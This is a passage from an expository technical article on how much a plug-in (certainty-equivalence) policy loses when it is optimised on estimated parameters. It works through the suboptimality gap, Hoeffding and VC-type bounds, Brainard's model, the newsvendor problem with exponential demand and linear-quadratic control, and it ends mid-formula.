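# How much is lost when a policy is optimised on estimated parameters

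## What a policy tuned on estimates can lose

A plug-in policy is a decision rule made by estimating the unknown numbers in a model from data, then optimising as if the estimates were true. Engineers design controllers this way, and retailers can set stock levels the same way. Estimates are never exact, so the rule usually performs somewhat worse than the best rule for the true numbers. Researchers in statistics, operations research, control theory and reinforcement learning (the study of how machines learn to make sequences of decisions) have studied how large that shortfall is and how fast it shrinks as data accumulate. Economists and control engineers call the approach certainty equivalence, while operations researchers call it estimate-then-optimise.

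Hardt and Recht (2021) concede in their machine-learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, that an engineer who optimises on a fitted model is solving the wrong problem. They also call the approach standard practice and judge it optimal or nearly optimal in a surprising number of settings.

### The quantities involved

In the newsvendor problem, a shop must order stock before it knows the day's demand, and it bears a cost for each unsold unit and each unit of demand it cannot meet. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem as one of its standard examples.

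The best decision depends on a parameter, an unknown quantity in the model, which here might be the average daily demand. Its true value is θ*. The shop computes an estimate θ̂ from its records of n past days, the calibration samples. A policy π is a rule for what to do in each situation; the simplest case is a single order quantity. The value V(π; θ) is the average performance of π when the parameter equals θ. If a problem has costs instead of rewards, V is minus the expected cost, so that higher is always better.

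Every policy therefore has a value for each possible θ. The shop can calculate V(π; θ̂), but it will earn V(π; θ*) on average. The difference between the two is the evaluation error of π.

Now let π* be the policy that maximises V(π; θ*), and let π̂, the plug-in policy, be the one that maximises V(π; θ̂). The suboptimality gap is

gap = V(π*; θ*) − V(π̂; θ*).

Both terms use the true parameter. The gap is never negative, and it can be zero even when the estimate is wrong, if the error doesn't change the choice. Elmachtoub and colleagues use "regret", "optimality gap" and "excess risk" for this same quantity. In much of the control literature, however, "regret" means the losses that accumulate while a system is still learning. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021) distinguish the two in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*. They score only the final decision, after data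 collection has ended, which is also what the suboptimality gap measures.

A small example shows what the gap leaves out. Option A has a true value of 0.50 and option B a true value of 0.55. The estimates are 0.56 for A and 0.53 for B, so the plug-in choice is A. The gap is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05. But the person who chose A expected 0.56 and gets 0.50, a disappointment of 0.06. These are different quantities, and other estimates of the same two options pull them apart completely:

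| Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Plug-in choice | Gap | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.53 | A | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | A | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | B | 0 | 0.15 |

The gap compares two options under the true parameter, while disappointment compares the chosen option's estimated value with its true value. Disappointment tends to be positive because optimising favours options whose estimated values happen to be too high. A manager who sees results fall short of the forecast cannot tell from that alone whether a better option was available.

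### From samples to parameter error

Suppose the two values are success rates, and an analyst tries each option n times. When the success rate is near one half, a single trial has a standard deviation σ of about 0.5. Variances of independent trials add, so the total of n trials has variance nσ², and the average has variance nσ²/n² = σ²/n. Its square root, σ/√n, is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. A hundred trials give a standard error of 0.05, so the error of 0.06 on option A is unremarkable. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes ten thousand trials.

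With several parameters, the correlations between the estimation errors can matter as much as their sizes. A covariance matrix records both, with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. If two estimates each have variance s² and their errors have correlation ρ, the error in their difference has variance 2s²(1 − ρ). An error that raises both estimates by about the same amount hardly affects a choice that depends only on which of them is larger.

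How small the errors can get depends on how sharply the data discriminate between neighbouring parameter values, and Fisher information measures this. Take the logarithm of the probability of an observation under the model, differentiate it with respect to θ, and average the square of that slope at the true value:

I(θ) = E[(∂ log p(z; θ)/∂θ)²].

For several parameters, the slopes form a vector, and I(θ) is the matrix of their averaged products. The Cramér–Rao inequality states that no unbiased estimator has a covariance below the inverse of the total information. Statisticians call an estimator efficient if it reaches this limit. *Optimal exploration strategies for finite horizon regret minimization* (2022) assumes efficiency in its analysis of adaptive control, so it sets the covariance of the error equal to the inverse information matrix. With independent samples, the information grows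 in proportion to n, so the limit is I(θ)⁻¹/n. One trial with success rate p carries information 1/(p(1 − p)), so the limit for n trials is p(1 − p)/n, the square of the standard error worked out above.

This steady growth is not guaranteed when a controller learns while operating. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) explains that such controllers can produce data with almost no information about some combinations of parameters, however long they run, if they stay close to optimal behaviour. The Cramér–Rao inequality is limited too, because it covers only unbiased estimators, and a deliberate bias sometimes reduces the total error. Wagenmaker and colleagues avoid this restriction with a Bayesian calculation, which gives a lower limit for every estimator in the systems they study.

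The gap depends on random samples, so a guarantee can either bound its average over repeated data sets or give a level that it does not exceed with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure. With 100 trials of each option in the example, the chance of wrongly choosing A is about 24 per cent by a normal approximation. The average gap is then 0.24 × 0.05, or 0.012, but the lowest level that holds with 95 per cent probability is 0.05, the whole difference between the options. With 1,000 trials of each, the chance of the wrong choice falls to a little over 1 per cent, the average gap falls to about 0.0006, and the level that holds with 95 per cent probability is zero.

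A bound on the average gap can be converted into one that holds with high probability, and vice versa, but the result is looser. If the average gap is at most g, Markov's inequality implies that the gap is at most g/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, with 100 trials and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.24, nearly five times the largest possible loss. Conversely, if the gap never exceeds B and stays below b with probability at least 1 − δ, its average is at most b + δB.

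Direct high-probability arguments give much tighter bounds than Markov's inequality. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which Hardt and Recht use, the average of n observations between 0 and 1 misses the true mean by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Solving for ε gives an error of at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability 1 − δ. For n = 100, that is 0.136 at 95 per cent confidence and 0.195 at 99.9 per cent, so making failure fifty times less likely widens the bound by less than half. Published results often mix high-probability bounds with bounds on averages. In the main theorem of Wagenmaker and colleagues, for example, the upper bound holds with probability 1 − δ and the lower bound applies to an average.

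### Simon, Theil and Brainard

The idea of acting on estimates as if they were certain is much older than these bounds, and the first theorem about it supported the practice. Herbert Simon published that theorem in *Econometrica* in 1956, and Theil extended it in the same journal in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957). Theil showed that, under some conditions, a planner who acts over several periods can find the best first-period action by treating every uncertain element as equal to its mean. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) credit Simon with the term and point to a similar result that Theil published in 1954.

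The conditions are that costs are quadratic, the system is linear and the uncertainty is purely additive. For a single decision the proof takes one line. Let the cost be (a − W)², where a is the action and W an uncertain quantity with mean w. Then

E[(a − W)²] = (a − w)² + Var(W).

The cross term vanishes because W − w averages to zero. The action appears only in (a − w)², so the best action is the same as if W were certain to equal w. The variance still adds to the expected loss, whatever a is. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online lecture, checks the multi-period version numerically. As the standard deviation of the shocks rises from 0 to 3, the optimal response to the state does not change, while the expected loss rises with the variance.

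The square is essential here. *Certainty equivalence* shows with a two-action example that if the cost is the plain distance |a − W|, acting on the mean can lead to an expected cost up to three times the optimum. Let W be −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01, and let the only permitted actions be −1 and +1. The mean of W is 0, which is equally far from both actions, so a planner who looks only at the mean may pick +1. The expected cost is 2.96 for +1 and 1 for −1.

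Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, point out that the result of setting a parameter equal to its mean can depend on how the modeller writes the parameter. Suppose b is equally likely to be 1 or 3. An engineer who describes the system through b will insert its mean, 2, which makes b² equal to 4, while one who describes the same system through b² will insert the mean of 1 and 9, which is 5.

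Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, looked at uncertainty about the effect of the action itself. A government or central bank chooses the size u of an intervention, the outcome is θu, and the target is y. The multiplier θ is uncertain, with mean m and variance v. The expected squared miss is

E[(y − θu)²] = (y − mu)² + vu².

Unlike Var(W) in the additive case, the term vu² grows with the action. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best action,

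u = y·m/(m² + v),

whereas the plug-in action is y/m. The best action deliberately falls short of the target on average, because a larger intervention makes the outcome more variable. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, works through the same model with an extra additive shock and confirms that the shock changes nothing in the rule.

This result is not a general case for caution, though economists have often read it as one. Barlevy cites later models in which uncertainty calls for a stronger response. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000) points out that even in Brainard's own formula, as the mean effect m gets smaller, the best action first grows to make up for the weaker instrument. It shrinks once m is less than one standard deviation from zero, because the risk that the intervention has the opposite of its intended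 effect then outweighs the need to compensate.

Suppose y = 10, m = 1 and v = 0.25. The plug-in action is 10, with an expected loss of 25, and Brainard's action is 8, with an expected loss of 20. Someone who knew θ would hit the target and lose nothing. The plug-in policy's average suboptimality gap is therefore 25, of which 20 comes from not knowing θ and only 5 from treating the estimate as exact. Simon, Theil and Brainard all studied the second component, because they compared the plug-in rule with the best rule for an equally uncertain planner. The suboptimality gap is a harsher measure because it compares the plug-in rule with a planner who knows θ*.

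The avoidable part equals y²v²/(m²(m² + v)), so it falls roughly with the square of the variance. If better data cut v from 0.25 to 0.01, the plug-in loss would fall to 1 and the avoidable part to about 0.01. This fits a result that Wagenmaker and colleagues proved for smooth losses in linear dynamical systems. Once the data set is large enough, no decision rule using the same data beats the plug-in rule by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

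In some problems, the plug-in rule stays inferior for a different reason. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, study controllers that estimate the current state of a system and then treat the estimate as exact. They bound the resulting loss in terms of the estimation error, for systems whose costs and dynamics vary smoothly. They also note that such a controller will never incur a cost to measure the true state, because it treats the state as already known.

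### How the gap depends on the error

Brainard's model also shows why the size of the parameter error does not determine the size of the loss. Suppose θ* is a fixed number and the planner acts on an estimate, u = y/θ̂. The gap is then y²(θ̂ − θ*)²/θ̂². With θ* = 1 and an estimate of 1.1, it is less than 1 per cent of y², close to the square of the error. With θ* = 0.2, an estimate of 0.38 gives a gap of 0.22y². An estimate of 0.02 is off by the same amount but gives a gap of 81y², compared with y² for doing nothing.

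Parameter error typically shrinks like 1/√n with n samples, so halving a gap that is proportional to the error takes four times the data, while halving one that is proportional to its square takes only twice as much. The number of samples needed for a particular decision therefore depends on whether the gap scales with the error, its square, or something worse.

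## A first bound: twice the largest evaluation error

Most results about the suboptimality gap start from the same few lines of algebra, which reduce bounding the gap to bounding evaluation errors. The algebra works for any set of policies and any method of estimating their values.

### The derivation

Let e(π) = V(π; θ̂) − V(π; θ*) be the evaluation error of policy π, which is positive when the estimate is too high. The true value of a policy is its estimated value minus this error. Making that substitution for both policies in the definition of the gap gives

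gap = e(π̂) − e(π*) − [V(π̂; θ̂) − V(π*; θ̂)].

The square brackets contain the plug-in policy's estimated lead over the policy that is truly best. This lead cannot be negative, because π̂ maximises the estimated value. Dropping it can only raise the right-hand side, so

gap ≤ e(π̂) − e(π*) ≤ |e(π̂)| + |e(π*)| ≤ 2 max |e(π)|,

where the maximum runs over all the policies under comparison.

In the earlier example, options A and B had true values of 0.50 and 0.55 and estimates of 0.56 and 0.53. The errors are 0.06 and −0.02, which differ by 0.08. Subtracting A's estimated lead of 0.03 gives the gap of 0.05 between the true values, while twice the largest error is 0.12. The loss can equal twice the largest error. If the true values are 0.50 and 0.60 and both estimates are 0.55, a planner who picks the worse option loses 0.10, twice the error of 0.05.

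The error at π̂ is harder to control than the error at π*. The best policy, π*, does not depend on the data, so its estimated value behaves like any other average. A guarantee for a single policy fixed in advance does not cover the plug-in policy π̂, because π̂ is chosen using the data, but a bound on the largest error across all candidate policies does. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets*, start from the same decomposition but choose the policy whose deliberately low value estimate is highest, which removes the error at the chosen policy from the bound.

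Some analyses stop before the last inequality and keep a separate limit for each of the two policies. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer agents' rewards from their behaviour and then plan for a changed environment. Their error limit for each policy depends on the states and actions that policy would reach. Large errors in evaluating a third policy therefore do not enter the sum.

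### When the optimiser stops early

The derivation assumes that a computer can find the policy with the highest estimated value. If it stops at a policy whose estimated value is within ε_opt of the maximum, the quantity in square brackets can be as low as −ε_opt, and the bound becomes

gap ≤ 2 max |e(π)| + ε_opt.

*Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026) uses this form for problems such as deciding which pupils should share a desk, where there can be too many possible seating plans for an exact search. It also splits the evaluation error into s, which comes from observing a sample of classrooms instead of the whole population, and r, which comes from estimating how a seating plan affects friendships and results. The bound is then 2s + 2r + ε_opt. Some algorithms compute an upper limit on ε_opt as they run, but with others the size of ε_opt remains unknown.

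If the evaluation errors may be as large as 0.05, they contribute 0.10 to the bound, and improving the optimiser's precision from 0.01 to 0.001 hardly changes the total. The bound can also be used to work out how small the errors must be to meet a target. For a gap of at most ε, *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) requires enough data to bring every policy's error below ε/2.

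### Errors that cancel

A shop that forgets to subtract its rent overstates the profit from every order quantity by the same amount, so it still orders the right quantity. Similarly, adding a constant c to every evaluation error leaves e(π̂) − e(π*) unchanged. The gap is at most this difference, so it cannot exceed the highest error minus the lowest. If all the errors lie between 0.20 and 0.22, this bound is 0.02, while twice the largest error is 0.44.

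*Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) keeps its bound in this difference form for as long as possible. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) concludes that a firm can choose the best treatment for each customer without accurate or unbiased estimates of the treatments' effects.

The common error may also vary from one situation to another, as long as it is the same for every action within a situation. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Pointwise or Pairwise* for learned reward functions, which developers use to train language models, among other things. For example, a prompt might attract high ratings whatever the response. They compare fitting the ratings themselves with fitting the differences between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt. Fitting differences removes the shared component and the bias it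 causes. But differences between responses can be less informative than the responses' own features, which raises the variance of the estimates. For linear models, Lee and colleagues found that either method can perform better.

### From parameter error to a rate

Suppose that changing θ by one unit changes the value of any policy by at most L:

|V(π; θ) − V(π; θ′)| ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ for every π,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. No evaluation error can then exceed L‖θ̂ − θ*‖, so

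gap ≤ 2L‖θ̂ − θ*‖.

Parameter error typically shrinks like 1/√n, and this bound shrinks at the same rate.

The condition requires a single L that holds for all policies, and Brainard's model does not have one. In that model, the value of an intervention u is −(y − θu)², whose slope in θ, 2u(y − θu), grows without limit as u grows. An estimate of 0.02 in place of 0.2 could therefore lead to a loss of 81y². Capping the intervention restores the bound. For example, if y = 1, u lies between 0 and 2 and θ lies between 0 and 1, the slope is never more than 4.

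When costs are linear in the decision, L is easy to find. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) considers problems such as routing vehicles when travel times are uncertain. The planner predicts a vector of costs from current conditions and chooses the decision with the lowest predicted total cost. The paper bounds the gap by 2B times the average length of the prediction error, where B is an upper bound on the length of the decision vector.

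Li and colleagues work out the whole chain from samples to gap for a linear reward model with d parameters, fitted by least squares. If the noise has a scale of about 1 and no vector of features is longer than 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

gap ≤ √(8d·ln(d/δ)/n) / √λ,

where λ measures how much the data vary in the direction they cover least. With d = 5, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.2, the bound is about 0.30. If λ falls to 0.002 because the records hardly vary in one direction, the bound rises to about 3.

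When a model has no convenient parameter vector, an analyst can still compare probability distributions. Suppose that, under every policy, the estimated probability of any event is within η of its true probability, and that payoffs lie between −M and M. Each evaluation error is then at most 2Mη, and the gap is at most 4Mη. For M = 1 and η = 0.01, the bound is 0.04. *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* derives this bound for errors in its model of how friendships form.

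### A list of candidate policies

Evaluation errors can also be bounded directly rather than through parameters. Suppose a shop compares K ordering rules. Once it knows a day's demand, it can work out what every rule would have earned, so it can score all K rules on the same n days. Let the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let the estimated value of each rule be its average payoff over those days. The unknown parameters are then the K true averages.

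For a single rule, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error of ε or more to 2·exp(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, which statisticians call the union bound. The chance that any of the K rules has an error of ε or more is therefore at most 2K·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

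gap ≤ 2√(ln(2K/δ)/(2n)).

For K = 100, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 4,000, or about 8.29, so each error is at most 0.064 and the gap is at most 0.13. If payoffs range from a to b instead, the version of Hoeffding's inequality in Krishnamurthy (2017), *Lecture 3*, multiplies both bounds by b − a.

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidate rules, K, because K appears only inside a logarithm. Going from a hundred rules to a million would raise the bound from 0.13 to 0.19. Lecture notes by Bloch contrast Hoeffding's inequality with the older Chebyshev inequality, which uses only the variance. Combined with the union bound, Chebyshev's inequality gives 1.41 for the same hundred rules, which is useless when payoffs cannot exceed 1.

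The union bound holds even when the errors of different rules are dependent, so the shop can evaluate all the rules on the same data. But the shop has to fix the list of rules before looking at the data. If the manager invents a rule after studying the records, K has to count every rule the manager might have invented.

### Infinitely many policies

A rule such as "place the large order when the forecast exceeds c" has infinitely many versions, one for each c, so ln K is infinite. But on n days with different forecasts, these versions produce only n + 1 different sequences of orders, because moving c between two neighbouring forecasts changes none of the orders. The number of distinct behaviours on the data can therefore replace the number of policies.

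The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how quickly this number can grow when there are two actions. It is the largest number of situations in which the policies can produce every possible combination of actions. For the threshold rule it is 1, because no threshold leads to a large order at the lower of two forecasts and a small order at the higher. If the VC dimension is V, the number of distinct behaviours grows no faster than about n to the power V, so V ln n roughly replaces ln K.

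The factor ln n can be removed. *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning* attributes this to chaining, which bounds the errors of a coarse selection of policies and then adds the smaller errors from moving to finer selections. Without the factor, the gap is of order √(V/n).

The Natarajan dimension, η, extends the idea to more than two actions. It is the largest number of situations to which we can assign pairs of different actions so that, whichever action we pick from each pair, some policy makes all the same choices. Hu and colleagues bound the largest evaluation error by a constant times √(η/n), where the constant depends on the available decisions and the confidence level. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

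For linear prediction rules, the dimension is close to the number of parameters. With five features and a choice among four actions, Hu and colleagues assemble results that place it between 12 and 20. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) uses the Natarajan dimension to find the smallest gap that any algorithm can guarantee when it learns which AI model should answer each prompt. *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules on Networked Populations* (2026) notes that if the dimension is zero, all the policies are the same, so choosing among them loses nothing.

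These results usually compare the chosen policy with the best policy in the class, not the best possible policy. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of methods for advising policymakers, identifies this benchmark and the limit on complexity as the two ingredients in the standard bounds. A simpler class reduces the estimation error, but its best member may perform worse, and more data cannot make up that difference.

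### Why the bound is usually loose

The bound does not assume that the best policy is unique, that values vary smoothly or that the data follow a particular distribution, so it is a useful starting point for unfamiliar problems. However, the maximum includes errors at policies nobody would choose. Suppose the earlier example also had an option C, with a true value of 0.10 and an estimate of 0.30. C has neither the highest true value nor the highest estimate, so the gap stays at 0.05. But the largest error rises from 0.06 to 0.20, which raises the bound from 0.12 to 0.40.

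The bound is loose even without such an option. When the analyst tried A and B 100 times each, the gap was at most 0.05 with 95 per cent probability, whereas the formula for K = 2 gives 0.30. With 1,000 trials of each, the gap was zero with at least 95 per cent probability, whereas the formula gives 0.09. The formula also does not account for favourable facts about the problem. For 100 candidates and 95 per cent confidence, it requires about 6,600 samples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05. If one of the candidates never makes a mistake, a result that Krishnamurthy quotes for prediction rules reduces this to 153.

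A more precise analysis covers only policies close to the best one. Suppose two policies act differently in 4 per cent of situations and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Their payoffs are identical in the other 96 per cent, so if both are evaluated on the same 1,000 samples, the difference between their average payoffs has a standard error of at most 0.0063. If each were evaluated on a separate set of 1,000 samples, the standard error could be as high as 0.022.

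Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026) use this effect in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* to study experiments that gradually shift people towards the treatments that seem to work. The probability of assigning an apparently inferior treatment at round t falls like t^(−α), where 0 ≤ α < 1. They assume that the sets of people on whom two policies disagree have finite VC dimension, which is equivalent to a finite Natarajan dimension when the number of treatments is finite. Earlier work had established a worst-case gap of order n^((α−1)/2). This is 1/√n when α = 0, but when α = 0.5, halving the gap takes sixteen times the data.

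Whitehouse and colleagues apply the bound twice. They first apply a crude version to all policies, which shows that the gap tends to zero, so the chosen policy eventually agrees with some optimal policy on almost everyone. The second application then involves only errors in comparisons between nearly identical policies, which are smaller. For any fixed population, the expected gap therefore shrinks faster than n^((α−1)/2). This is consistent with the worst-case result because the sample size at which the improvement appears can differ between populations. They acknowledge that their theorem does not specify how much faster the gap shrinks. In their simulations, the improvement came more slowly for larger α.

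The Lipschitz bound can be much larger than the actual loss in simple problems. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a number x is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the planner picks z between −1 and 1 at an expected cost of xz. The best choice is −1 when x is positive and +1 when it is negative. The planner knows this rule except for the switching point, which is 0, and estimates it from n noisy observations as θ̂, with variance σ²/n. Mistakes occur only when x lies between 0 and θ̂, where both choices cost nearly the same. The average loss is θ̂²/2, so the expected gap is σ²/(2n). With σ = 1 and n = 1,000, that is 0.0005, while the Lipschitz bound gives about 0.05, a hundred times as much. This ratio grows like √n, so the bound becomes more misleading as the data improve.

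## Continuous decisions: the loss grows with the square of the error

When a shop chooses an order quantity, or an engineer sets the strength of a controller, a small error in the estimates usually leads to a decision close to the best one. A smooth cost curve is nearly flat around its lowest point, so the cost rises very little. The loss is then proportional to the square of the parameter error, and it shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

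### The second-order expansion

Let C(a, θ) be the expected cost of decision a when the parameter equals θ, so that C is the negative of the value V. Let a(θ) be the best decision for θ, and write a* for a(θ*). Suppose for now that a and θ are single numbers. If a* is an interior optimum, meaning that the decision-maker could move a little in either direction, the slope of the cost at a* is zero. The first surviving term of the Taylor expansion is then the squared one:

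C(a, θ*) − C(a*, θ*) ≈ ½c(a − a*)²,

where c is the curvature, the second derivative of the cost with respect to a. The plug-in decision is a(θ̂). If the best decision changes at the rate s as θ changes, a(θ̂) misses a* by about s(θ̂ − θ*), and

gap ≈ ½cs²(θ̂ − θ*)².

The product cs² is the task Hessian, H. With several decisions and parameters, c and s become matrices, H = sᵀcs, and

gap ≈ ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ*).

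A more sharply curved cost increases the loss from a given error in the decision, but it also makes the best decision less sensitive to θ. Let m be the cross-derivative, the amount by which a unit change in θ changes the slope of the cost in a. Differentiating the condition that the slope is zero gives s = −m/c, and therefore H = m²/c. For a given m, the second effect is stronger, so H falls as c rises.

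For the average gap, let Σ be the covariance matrix of √n(θ̂ − θ*), and suppose that any bias in the estimate is small compared with 1/√n. Multiplying out the quadratic form gives one term for each pair of parameters: an entry of H times the product of two errors. That product averages the matching entry of Σ divided by n. Adding up the terms gives

average gap ≈ tr(HΣ)/(2n),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For an efficient estimator, Σ is the inverse of the Fisher information in one sample.

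Tan and Frazier (2022), in *Regret Bounds and Experimental Design for Estimate-then-Optimize*, use a small example with two parameters. The cost of a decision x is θ₁x²/2 + θ₀x, and the parameters are close to θ₀ = 10 and θ₁ = 5. At those values the best decision is −θ₀/θ₁ = −2, the curvature is 5 and the cross-derivatives are 1 and −2. If e₀ and e₁ are the two estimation errors, the gap is about (e₀ − 2e₁)²/10. An analyst who overestimates both parameters by 10 per cent loses nothing, because the ratio is still right. If the errors are independent and a single measurement has variance 1 for θ₀ and 3 for θ₁, the average gap after n measurements of each is (1 + 4 × 3)/(10n), or 1.3/n. Errors in θ₁ account for twelve thirteenths of it. A constant added to the cost would not affect the gap, so Tan and Frazier point out that any samples used to estimate one are wasted.

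The expansion is an approximation, but Tan and Frazier also prove an upper bound of the same form for smooth costs whose curvature never falls below a positive level ρ near the optimum. The gap is at most

(4β₁/ρ²)(‖D(θ̂ − θ*)‖² + (β₂²/4)‖θ̂ − θ*‖⁴),

where D is the matrix of cross-derivatives, β₁ is an upper limit on the curvature and β₂ limits a third derivative. If the curvature is constant, the leading term is eight times the one in the expansion. If D is zero, only the fourth power of the error remains, although Tan and Frazier regard such problems as rare.

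The expansion can be useless when the error is large. In Brainard's model, H is 2y²/θ*². In the earlier example, where θ* is 0.2 but is estimated as 0.02, the expansion gives a loss of 0.81y², one hundredth of the true loss of 81y².

### The newsvendor with exponential demand

The newsvendor's average loss has an exact formula when daily demand follows an exponential distribution with mean θ. Each unit of unmet demand costs b and each unsold unit costs h. Demand exceeds an order q with probability e^(−q/θ), and when it does, the average excess is θ. The expected shortage is therefore θe^(−q/θ), the expected surplus is q − θ plus the expected shortage, and

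C(q, θ) = h(q − θ) + (b + h)θe^(−q/θ).

On a single day, the cost has a sharp corner where the order equals demand, but averaging over all possible demands smooths it out. Setting the slope of the expected cost to zero gives e^(−q/θ) = h/(b + h), so the best order is kθ with k = ln((b + h)/h), and its expected cost is hkθ. For b = 9, h = 1 and a mean demand of 100, the best order is about 230 units. The shop then runs out one day in ten, and its expected cost is about 230 a day.

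A shop that doesn't know θ orders k times the average of its n recorded demands. To find the expected cost, it is enough to average e^(−q/θ) over all possible records. Each recorded day contributes a factor of 1/(1 + k/n), so

average gap = (b + h)θ[(1 + k/n)^(−n) − e^(−k)].

The expansion gives the same result to leading order. At the best order the curvature is h/θ, and the order changes by k for each unit change in θ, so H = hk²/θ. A single exponential demand has variance θ², which makes tr(HΣ)/(2n) equal to hθk²/(2n). As a share of the optimal cost this is k/(2n). For b = 9 and h = 1, the exact and approximate values are:

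| Days of records | Standard error of the mean | Exact average gap, share of optimal cost | k/(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 88% | 115% |
| 10 | 32% | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 1.15% | 1.15% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.115% | 0.115% |

The Lipschitz bound also applies here. Changing θ by one unit changes the expected cost of any order by at most 9, so the average gap is at most 2 × 9 times the average error. With 100 days of records, this bound is 78 per cent of the optimal cost, nearly seventy times the true loss.

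Individual shops can do better or worse than the average, and the direction of the error matters. Underestimating mean demand by 30 per cent adds 13.2 per cent to the cost, while overestimating it by the same amount adds 8.3 per cent. The quadratic approximation gives 10.4 per cent for both.

Since shortages are the more expensive mistake, a shop might order slightly more than the plug-in rule gives. The best multiple of the sample mean is n(e^(k/(n+1)) − 1), which for ten days of records is 2.328 instead of 2.303. The change lowers the average gap only from 11.25 to 11.24 per cent of the optimal cost. When a shortage costs 99 times as much as a surplus, the correction lowers the gap from 27.5 to 24.2 per cent with ten days of records, but only from 2.35 to 2.31 per cent with a hundred. The saving is of order 1/n² because the best multiple differs from k by an amount of order 1/n and the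 cost is flat around the best multiple.

The shop could also ignore the exponential model and order the 90th percentile of its recorded demands. For large n this loses about bθ/(2n), compared with hθk²/(2n) for the plug-in rule. With b = 9 and h = 1 the ratio is 9 to 5.3, so the percentile rule needs about 70 per cent more data to get the loss as low. The plug-in rule's advantage depends on demand being exponential, and a later section covers the case where it isn't.

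The square law also holds only if the optimum is interior. If the shop has room for only 200 units, it should order 200, where the slope of the cost is not zero. A small error in θ̂ then does no harm, because the shop still orders 200. But once the estimate of mean demand falls below about 87, the shop orders less than 200, and the loss at first grows in proportion to the shortfall. An order of 190 costs an extra 4.2 a day.

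### Can another rule use the data better?

For linear dynamical systems, Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that tr(HΣ)/n limits every decision rule, including the plug-in rule. These systems evolve as x' = Ax + Bu + w, where x is the current state, u the input, w random noise with variance σ² and x' the next state. An engineer records T steps, fits A and B by least squares and makes a single decision. Let Γ be the average of the squares and products of the recorded states and inputs. Then σ²Γ⁻¹ replaces Σ, with one copy of Γ for each component of the state.

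The theorem has two halves. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plug-in rule's gap is at most a constant times

σ² · ln(d/δ) · tr(HΓ⁻¹)/T,

plus a remainder of order T^(−3/2), where d is the number of state variables. And for any rule whatever, some parameter value close to θ* makes the average gap at least

(σ²/3) · tr(HΓ⁻¹)/T,

minus a remainder of order T^(−5/4).

The words "close to θ*" are necessary because a rule can do well at one parameter value by luck. A shop that ignores its records and always orders 230 units loses nothing if mean demand happens to be 100, but does badly if the mean is 150. The lower bound therefore applies to the worst case within a small neighbourhood of θ*. The neighbourhood's radius shrinks like T^(−5/12), slightly more slowly than the estimation error, so one cannot tell from the data which of the nearby values is true.

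Wagenmaker and colleagues prove the lower bound by recovering an estimate of θ from a rule's decision. If the decision has a small gap, this estimate is accurate in the directions that H weights. A rule whose gap was consistently below the bound would therefore give a better estimate of θ than the noise in the data permits.

The theorem assumes that the loss and the best decision are three times differentiable near the truth, that the system is stable without control, that the recorded inputs disturb it in every direction, and that T is large enough. Its constants and logarithm do not rule out another rule that is several times better. The exact newsvendor calculation is sharper, because it shows that adjusting the multiple changes only the 1/n² term, but it covers a narrower problem. Only Γ depends on how the engineer collected the data, and the later section on sample sizes uses this to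 choose experiments.

### Linear-quadratic control

Control engineers have studied the square law most closely in the linear quadratic regulator. The state x might hold a drone's position and speed relative to a target, and the input u might be the thrust of its motors. The state evolves as x' = Ax + Bu + w, and each step has cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu. To minimise the long-run average cost, the controller has to balance deviations from the target against effort.

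When A and B are known, the best policy is u = −Kx for a fixed matrix K, the gain. Engineers compute K from a matrix P that solves the discrete Riccati equation. P determines the future cost from each starting state, and the lowest achievable average cost is the noise variance times the trace of P. To get the plug-in controller, engineers solve the same equation with the estimates Â and B̂.

It is not obvious that the square law should hold here, because a small modelling error acts at every step and its effects could accumulate. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that it does hold when the estimates are close enough. Let ε be an upper limit on the errors in A and B, measured by the most that each error matrix can stretch a vector. Then

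gap ≤ C · ε²,

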